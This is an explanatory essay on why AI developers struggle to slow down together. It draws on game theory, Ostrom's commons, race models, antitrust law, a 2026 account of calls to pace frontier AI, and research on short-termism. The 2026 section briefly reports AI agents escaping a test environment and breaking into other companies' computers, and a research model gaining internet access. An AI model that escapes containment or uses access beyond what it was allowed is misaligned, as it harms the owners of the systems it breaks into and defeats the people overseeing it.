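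Suppose inspectors visit B, and A's confidence that B will slow rises from 40% to 90%. In the assurance game, A's best choice changes from racing to slowing. Racing remains A's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, because it is worth one point more than slowing however confident A is. Trust and verification are therefore enough in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma also requires consequences for cheating. A penalty of 2 points for racing while the other developer slows would turn the first table into the second.

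If the developers choose again every month, inspection can lead to such a penalty without a court. Suppose A goes back to racing for good once inspectors catch B cheating. B gains one point in the month it cheats and loses two in every later month. This deters B unless a one-month lead could settle the race permanently, which people fear could happen if AI systems begin to design their own successors.

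### Small groups, large groups and shared pastures

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are worse than small ones at providing things that benefit every member. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 and produces benefits worth $60, which the members share equally whether or not they helped to pay. In a group of three, each member gains $20, so any one of them would be willing to pay the whole cost. In a group of 60, each member gains $1 and nobody pays, although the measure is still worth six times what it costs. Olson thought large groups succeed mainly when someone can compel members to contribute, or can reward only those who do.

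Only a few companies build frontier AI, but their caution would protect an enormous number of people. A company that delays a dangerous model bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Its position is therefore closer to that of a member of the group of 60 than to that of a member of a small group.

Groups can nevertheless restrain themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the common mountain pasture as they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Anyone who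 took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was, so the fishers could enforce the rule themselves.

Ostrom also studied communities that failed. In the communities that lasted, people generally knew who had the right to use the resource, had a say in the rules, and monitored one another. They punished a first offense lightly and repeated offenses more severely.

AI developers lack many of the conditions that helped the communities Ostrom studied restrain themselves. One company cannot see another's training runs, and new competitors can appear in any country. A light punishment for a first offense is little use if that offense could be a catastrophe. Ostrom's cases show that a group can restrain itself without a ruler, but those communities had decades or centuries to adjust their rules.

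### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

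Suppose two teams have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each regards losing as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows how capable either of them is, each does best to choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. Choosing more safety would lower a team's chance of winning, while choosing less would raise the chance that its victory ends in disaster.

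Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team will cut its safety almost to zero if that lets it win, because losing is no better than a disaster. To stay ahead, the stronger team must therefore keep its safety level no higher than its lead. If it leads by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% risk of disaster. The average lead is one-third, so the average risk rises to 67%.

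Knowledge helps a team that is far ahead, since it can see that it has time to be careful. But close races are more common in the model, and there the knowledge lets a team cut its precautions as far as it must to win. With five informed teams, the average gap between the best two is only one-sixth, and the risk is 83%. Less hostility lowers the risk, which falls from 67% to 42% if each of two informed teams values its rival's safe victory half as much as its own.

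The result is about knowing rivals' capabilities, whereas cooperation in the assurance game depends on knowing that rivals are keeping their safety promises. Inspectors might therefore do the most good by reporting whether a company follows its safety rules without revealing how strong its unreleased models are. The highest risks also depend on assuming that each team regards defeat as no better than a disaster. Teams that feared extinction more than defeat would be more careful.

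### One mistaken actor out of ten

A group can go wrong even without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

Suppose ten developers can each release an AI system that would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. The chance that all ten hold back is about 60% (0.95¹⁰), so there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic developer determines the outcome, even if the other nine have judged correctly.

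If a developer needed at least one of the other nine to agree before going ahead, the chance of a wrong release would fall to 9%. If a majority of the ten had to agree, the chance would be less than three in a million. These figures hold only if the developers' mistakes are independent. Requiring agreement can also block a release that would have done good.

### A catastrophe with a known threshold

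In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether groups could cooperate to avoid a catastrophe that everyone knew about. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, the first ten at a cost of €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

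When students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. Suppose each member plans to give 15 chips, at a cost of €6. A student who expects 135 chips from the other nine can pay €6 or lose €15, so she pays. The known threshold makes the game resemble an assurance game, in which each player cooperates if the others do. In some groups the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, but this uncertainty had little effect on how often groups reached the threshold.

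Other groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Cooperation collapsed, and they typically gave fewer than 100, which made the catastrophe certain. Once the pool holds 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student who gives it, and she also gets €0.05 back, but the chip costs her €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so uncertainty about the threshold had turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

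Students in every group knew that a catastrophe was possible and how to prevent it, and knew that the others knew too. Agreeing that the danger existed was therefore not enough, because each student also had to see that her own contribution would make the difference. With AI, nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes uncontrollable, so a company can accept that some future system would be too dangerous but doubt that its next one will be. Students playing once for small sums are only a rough model of companies that can learn as they go and watch one another for years.

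### The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

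In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' computers. A week later, employees of several leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development.

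The employees did not ask any company to slow down immediately. In an interview for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

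On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI's growing ability to build its own successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he believed, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. "Pacing" did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

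1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

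ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

*Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) reports that within a day, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Amodei also asked the US government to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

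#### The White House and the courts

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and he complained that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposes a halt, arguing that China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. A day later, Trump said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

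The companies faced a legal obstacle to acting together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to stop developing and selling products. Safety may not be a defense, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

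A company that pauses by itself runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact with inspections and penalties is more likely to work, but those features also help prove that an agreement exists. The law thus discourages the steps that would solve an assurance game, and discourages even more strongly those that would solve a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

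On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If public statements can lead to a lawsuit, companies have a reason to stop telling one another what they would do if the others slowed down.

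Eleven days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that Trump wanted to replace "artificial intelligence". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they accepted:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
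- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors.

The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may proceed. Trump called it "morally binding". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI announced a range of more autonomous products on the same day.

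#### Evaluators and summits

The companies did carry out the first step of Amodei's plan. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

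International progress was mostly talk. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that neither government had put this in writing.

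An incident channel could still help either government distinguish an accident from an attack, but it does not let one country check whether the other has slowed down.

#### An argument about where to set the limit

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American legislation require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to limit the speed of AI development enough to prevent full self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without people, and to regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. He still regarded a complete stop as unworkable and undesirable.

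On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

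Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, because this training can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

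A shared measure would help with one of the problems in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, because everyone could see who had crossed the limit. But the students in the experiment also knew that they would lose €15 if they missed the known threshold. Companies could agree on a perplexity limit without knowing whether danger begins above it, below it or at some ability that perplexity does not measure. Each company would then have less reason to believe that its own restraint prevents a catastrophe.

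#### Whether development slowed

OpenAI's recent pauses show that a company can stop some work for a short time without waiting for its rivals. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

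Nolan reports that the government also had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models suspended for several weeks and forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted the use of finished models, but work on later ones could continue.

No public evidence shows that the frontier as a whole slowed down. Both companies released stronger models in November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The figure was about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both in use by October. Progress might have been faster still without the pauses, but by early December no company had committed to a specific limit on speed that another company could verify.

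### Whether the companies are really trapped

The companies' public statements fit an assurance game better than a "classic prisoner's dilemma", which is what Axios called the situation and how Martin thinks the companies see it. If Anthropic would really slow down once its rivals verifiably did, it prefers joint caution to racing ahead alone, and the main thing missing is verification.

However, a company that secretly planned to race would say the same, since it would gain if rivals believed the promise and slowed down. Financial incentives also make the situation more like a prisoner's dilemma. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. OpenAI postponed its offering, while Anthropic went ahead in November.

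A company's sacrifices reveal more about its preferences than its promises do. Admitting inspectors is a small sacrifice for a company with something to hide, and OpenAI lost some time by pausing. Both actions are weak evidence that the companies prefer joint caution. Offering them an enforceable agreement would be a better test, but nobody has done so.

Amodei believes competition can also improve safety. He says that when new employees tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. This "race to the top" would change the payoffs because caution would attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic must also race toward superintelligence to play this role, which encourages others to race too. He argues that this is not worth it if the resulting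 safety practices are still inadequate. The race model supports his worry, since another strong competitor tends to shrink the leader's margin, which reduces the leader's safety.

#### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that make them. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to favor the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei denied the accusation at the time (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In September 2026, Sacks added that the companies wanted to slow down because they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

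In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. In a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Others were willing to give up large sums to speak freely. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that by 2017 he was worried that competing companies would neglect safety.

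This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell products or gain favorable rules. It is weaker evidence for the remedies they propose, since people can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer the solution that suits their employer. A self-interested warning can also be true. Sacks's point about damages suggests a remedy. If a company must pay for the harm its AI causes, racing alone becomes less profitable, which may turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

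#### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting AI companies design their own restraints. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that without that government power behind them, evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's staff earn will eventually want jobs there. He expects them to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose auditors failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron.

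How damaging this is depends on the game. In an assurance game, honest and well-informed evaluators need no power to punish, because they only have to tell rivals whether a company is keeping its word. Karpf's concerns about pay would still give people a reason to doubt the evaluators' honesty. In a prisoner's dilemma, a report that a company is cheating achieves little unless someone acts on it. Only governments can impose fines, and in September the White House chose to rely on the companies to police themselves.

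Amodei's November proposals partly meet the objection, because they would legally require embedded evaluators. But they are still one company's proposals, and Karpf wants regulators to use the powers they already have. Government control has its own dangers, especially if it concentrates power over AI among a few people.

#### Whether self-interest could lead to a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that states must race. It extends the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to two states that each either race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. *C* can be larger than 1, so losing control of AI can be worse than losing the race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe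 if the racer wins, while pausing carries none.

Take equally capable states, *W* = 1, and the moderate level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use in one of their examples. Their formulas then give three outcomes:

- If *C* is below about 0.8, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 0.8 and 2.2, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in an assurance game.
- If *C* is above about 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does.

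A state therefore has reason to pause alone if it considers a catastrophe a little more than twice as bad as victory is good. People who think AI could cause extinction would usually consider it far worse than that. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning (*W* = 0.7), the two thresholds fall to about 0.2 and 1.2. Convincing governments that second place is tolerable, and that the winner of the AI race does not take everything, would therefore make a pause easier.

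A race can be worse when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both states made the same choice, and *C* is 1. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. This matches Johnson's fear about China, though with *C* above about 1.6, the rival would also be willing to pause if the leader did.

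The model may overstate the appeal of a real moratorium. A state that pauses in the model still has a chance of winning, because it continues toward superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. A real moratorium would remove that chance while it lasted, and a slower program might remove only part of the 15% risk. The results also depend on how certain the stronger competitor is to win. When its win is more certain, equal states with *W* = 1 do not pause unconditionally until *C* reaches about 8.9.

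Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023 as evidence that people see the danger as increasingly serious. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but anyone can check the paper's mathematics. The evidence about governments is less convincing after September 2026, when the US president dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, because a state acts on how serious its leaders think the danger is, however serious it really is.

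The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. An American administration also has to win elections every few years, so it may race because the benefits would arrive before the next vote, even if the country would be better off waiting.

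## Why institutions neglect the distant future

Short-termism can lead a government or company to neglect a danger it has foreseen, even when it has no competitors. But people have good reasons to care more about near benefits than distant ones, so preferring the present is not always a failure.

### How discounting works

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies the value of a benefit or harm for each year of delay. Someone with a discount factor of 0.90 values $100 a year from now as much as $90 today, and $100 two years from now as much as $81. Over long periods, small differences in the discount factor lead to large differences in value. A harm of $1 million a century from now counts as about $366,000 today with a discount factor of 0.99, but as only $27 with a factor of 0.90.

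Some discounting of future benefits is sensible because money invested today earns a return, people may die before the benefits arrive, and plans for distant years often go wrong. None of these reasons implies that a person's suffering matters less because she is born later. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments simply because they are later.

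Impatience can also be expressed as a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit must grow each year to make the wait worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite an average rate of about 33% a year from experiments on individuals, compared with about 5% in models of whole economies. $100 ten years from now is worth about $6 today at the 33% rate and about $61 at the 5% rate. The experimental estimates vary widely with circumstances.

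A person who applies the same discount factor every year can keep to a plan. With a factor of 0.90, she will refuse to wait an extra year for a 4% larger benefit (0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936), whether the wait would start now or in twenty years. A group can lack this consistency even when every member has it.

### When patient and impatient people decide together

Suppose two people manage a fund and give each other's interests equal weight. One is patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, and the other is impatient, with a factor of 0.90. The fund can give each of them a benefit worth 100 in 20 years or one worth 104 in 21 years.

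| | Value to the patient member | Value to the impatient member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 years ahead** | | | |
| 100 in year 20 | 81.8 | 12.2 | **47.0** |
| 104 in year 21 | 84.2 | 11.4 | **47.8** |
| **When year 20 arrives** | | | |
| 100 at once | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| 104 a year later | 103.0 | 93.6 | **98.3** |

Twenty years ahead, waiting for the larger benefit has the higher average value to the two members, so the pair plans to wait. When the date arrives, they take the smaller benefit at once. Neither has changed their mind, since the patient member always wanted to wait and the impatient member never did. But the impatient member cares so little about anything 20 years away that the patient member's wishes decide the plan. The impatient member cares more about the outcome as the date approaches, and the pair still prefers to wait when it is nine years off but not when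 it is eight.

This pattern is called present bias. A government with present bias can sincerely promise to invest in safety ten years from now and then put off the investment when the time comes.

The economists Jackson and Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) that the problem is general. Their theorem covers groups whose members are each consistent over time but discount the future at different rates. It assumes that the group ranks its options with a single scoring rule and prefers one plan to another whenever every member does. Such a group must be inconsistent over time unless it always follows one member's preferences. If it adds up its members' interests with fixed weights, the inconsistency always takes the form of present bias.

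In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to choose payments for others who differed in patience. Three-quarters of these planners showed present bias, and less than 2% chose consistently over time. The results fit the theorem, though the planners might have chosen this way because they are present-biased in their own lives.

Voting does not solve the problem. Suppose a committee of three votes on plans that produce benefits over three years. Member 1 cares only about this year, Member 2 halves a benefit's value for each year of delay, and Member 3 counts every year equally.

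| | This year | Next year | Year after | Value to Member 1 | Value to Member 2 | Value to Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 40 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 72 |
| **Plan B** | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| **Plan C** | 20 | 50 | 16 | 20 | 49 | 86 |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, Members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and Members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever plan the committee adopts, a majority prefers another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. Jackson and Yariv showed that such cycles arise under any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator, unless the range of possible plans is severely restricted.

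Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem assumes a group will weigh its members the same way each time it decides. A group can be consistent if the weights shift over time toward its more patient members. In the fund example, the impatient member's weight would have to fall from 50% to 13% over the 20 years for the pair to wait as planned.

Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each of them half, and ten years later Ada, who is impatient, has spent much more of her share than Bertha. If the planner now gave the sisters equal weight again, some of Bertha's savings would go to Ada. Keeping the original division seems fairer, but then Ada's wishes count for less in later years because she has already had more of what she wanted.

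Millner and Heal concede that fixed weights may better describe decisions between generations. Impatient voters in 2046 will not accept a plan, made by their parents in 2026, that counts each of their votes as 13% of a vote. A state will therefore find it harder to avoid present bias than two people dividing an inheritance would.

Elections can make even a single politician inconsistent over time. Suppose she benefits from a project only while in office, and has an even chance of holding office in any later term. She would rather have a benefit of 100 this term than 150 next term, because the later benefit is worth only 75 to her. But she would rather have 150 two terms from now than 100 next term, because both are equally uncertain and are worth 75 and 50 to her. If she wins the next election, she will face the first choice again and take the smaller benefit. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021)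 cites work by the economist Bård Harstad that traces policymakers' inconsistency to this kind of uncertainty.

### What voters reward

Politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to prepare for disasters if voters reward only the cleanup. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters behave this way, using data from 3,141 American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party with disaster damage and with federal spending on disaster relief and preparation, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

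Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparation had no detectable effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and $15 over the long run. An additional dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average dollar did, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

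Voters may have been rewarding checks more than relief as such. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Shared benefits such as clearing debris did not, and almost all spending on preparation paid for shared benefits. Simple shortsightedness does not explain the pattern well. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spread over three years, though it should have won more votes if voters rewarded only what was recent. Preparation projects that began and ended within one presidential term also won no votes, so voters were not simply crediting the wrong president.

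Fifteen years later, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenged the idea that voters do not value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents still preferred prevention when given arguments for putting relief first. They also favored imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention.

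Surveys can overstate support for a measure that sounds responsible, and these respondents were not a random sample of the country. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. In 2006, for example, Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control.

The two studies can both be right. Voters may want prevention but rarely hear about it, because the floods that levees prevent don't make the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Americans similarly misjudge public support for climate policy, but legislators also write the budgets.

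Attention to a danger can also fade quickly. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The 2006 survey question allowed two answers, which explains some of the drop but probably not most of it.

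A politician who funds AI safety testing faces the same problem as one who funds a levee. If the tests keep a dangerous model off the market, voters see no accident and may conclude that the testing was unnecessary. Publicizing such cases would help if Gilens and colleagues are right that voters reward prevention when they know about it.

### Earnings targets

Company executives report to investors every quarter, far more often than politicians face voters. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly in American public companies, and interviewed 20 more. They found that 78% would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

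A companion paper, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), describes what executives said they would do if they were about to miss an earnings target. About 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed some value. One executive said his company had four very valuable long-term projects and enough money for all of them, but pursued only two because he was worried about the next few quarters' targets.

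Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a hypothetical project that would return 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%. The project is worth doing, but it would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. If the company would still exactly meet analysts' forecasts, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If it would miss the forecasts by ten cents, they put it at 59%.

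The answers to another version of the question suggest that the target may explain only part of executives' behavior. If the company was going to miss the forecast by 40 or 50 cents anyway, the ten cents should hardly have mattered, but the chance of going ahead was only about 52%. Perhaps executives become more cautious about any new spending when earnings are poor.

Only 10.4% of the executives who received the survey answered it, and people don't always do what they say they would. Most of those who would sacrifice value thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because a missed target can cause the share price to collapse. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," said one. An executive in that position may care about the long run but work in a market where she could lose her job for acting on it. Graham and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give investors less quarterly guidance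 and that boards focus more on long-term goals, though they did not test these remedies.

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), the economist Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism has done much damage. Critics had been complaining about it since about 1980, he argues, and if they had been right, American companies' profits should have suffered by 2017. Instead, profits were near record highs. Investors had also paid high prices for young companies that were years from making money.

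Kaplan's argument is about benefits that the company itself will eventually receive. A company can be patient about its own profits and still neglect a harm that will fall mainly on other people. The survey is more worrying for AI safety, because research and maintenance were among the first things executives would cut. Safety work also costs money now, and its benefits don't appear in the next quarter's earnings.

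### Whether fear of extinction makes people less patient

Warnings about a catastrophe could make short-termism worse. Growiec and Prettner argue that people have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction, when they think extinction is more likely.

In one model, humanity faces a fixed chance *M* of extinction each year, and each person faces a separate chance *m* of dying. A selfish person uses the discount factor (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), because she benefits from a later year only if she and humanity both survive until then. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself can disregard her own death if the population stays constant, because children replace the people who die. She still has to account for extinction, which would leave no descendants, so her discount factor is 1 − *M*.

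A benefit 50 years from now keeps 95% of its value if the annual risk *M* is 0.1%, but only 36% if *M* is 2%. A long research program that is worth its cost at the lower risk may not be worth it at the higher one.

Efforts to reduce the risk itself can also become less attractive when the risk is higher. If the yearly risk is a constant *M*, humanity can expect to survive for about 1/*M* years. Reducing the risk from 2% to 1% raises this from 50 years to 100. Reducing it from 10% to 9% raises it only from 10 years to 11, because most of the danger remains.

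This result depends on the risk lasting forever. Suppose instead that the risk is exceptionally high this year and 1% a year after that. If humanity survives this year, it can then expect to last another 100 years. Removing a 10% risk this year therefore adds 10 expected years, and removing a 20% risk adds 20, so the incentive to remove the risk grows with its size. Many people who worry about AI see it this way, as a dangerous transition that humanity must get through once.

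The argument also assumes that people doubt that the remedy will work. Growiec and Prettner recognize that if people believe a measure such as a pause in dangerous AI development will work, they will expect a lower risk and become more patient again. Warnings may therefore do more good when they come with a credible plan for reducing the risk.

The effect is small at the probabilities most experts give. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100 averages out to a risk of about 0.14% a year, which lowers the value of a benefit 20 years from now by less than 3%, while an ordinary discount rate of 5% lowers it by 62%. The paradox would matter much more to someone who expected extinction within a decade or two.

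Growiec and Prettner did not test whether frightened people become less patient. They observe that governments mostly behave as if the risk of extinction were zero. The paradox therefore describes what might happen after governments accept the danger and does not explain why they have neglected it so far.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a perfectly patient government may act too late because it does not know what to do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can change a technology most easily when it is new, before they know which changes it needs. A town without cars can easily keep them out of its center, but this is much harder once people have moved to suburbs they can reach only by car.

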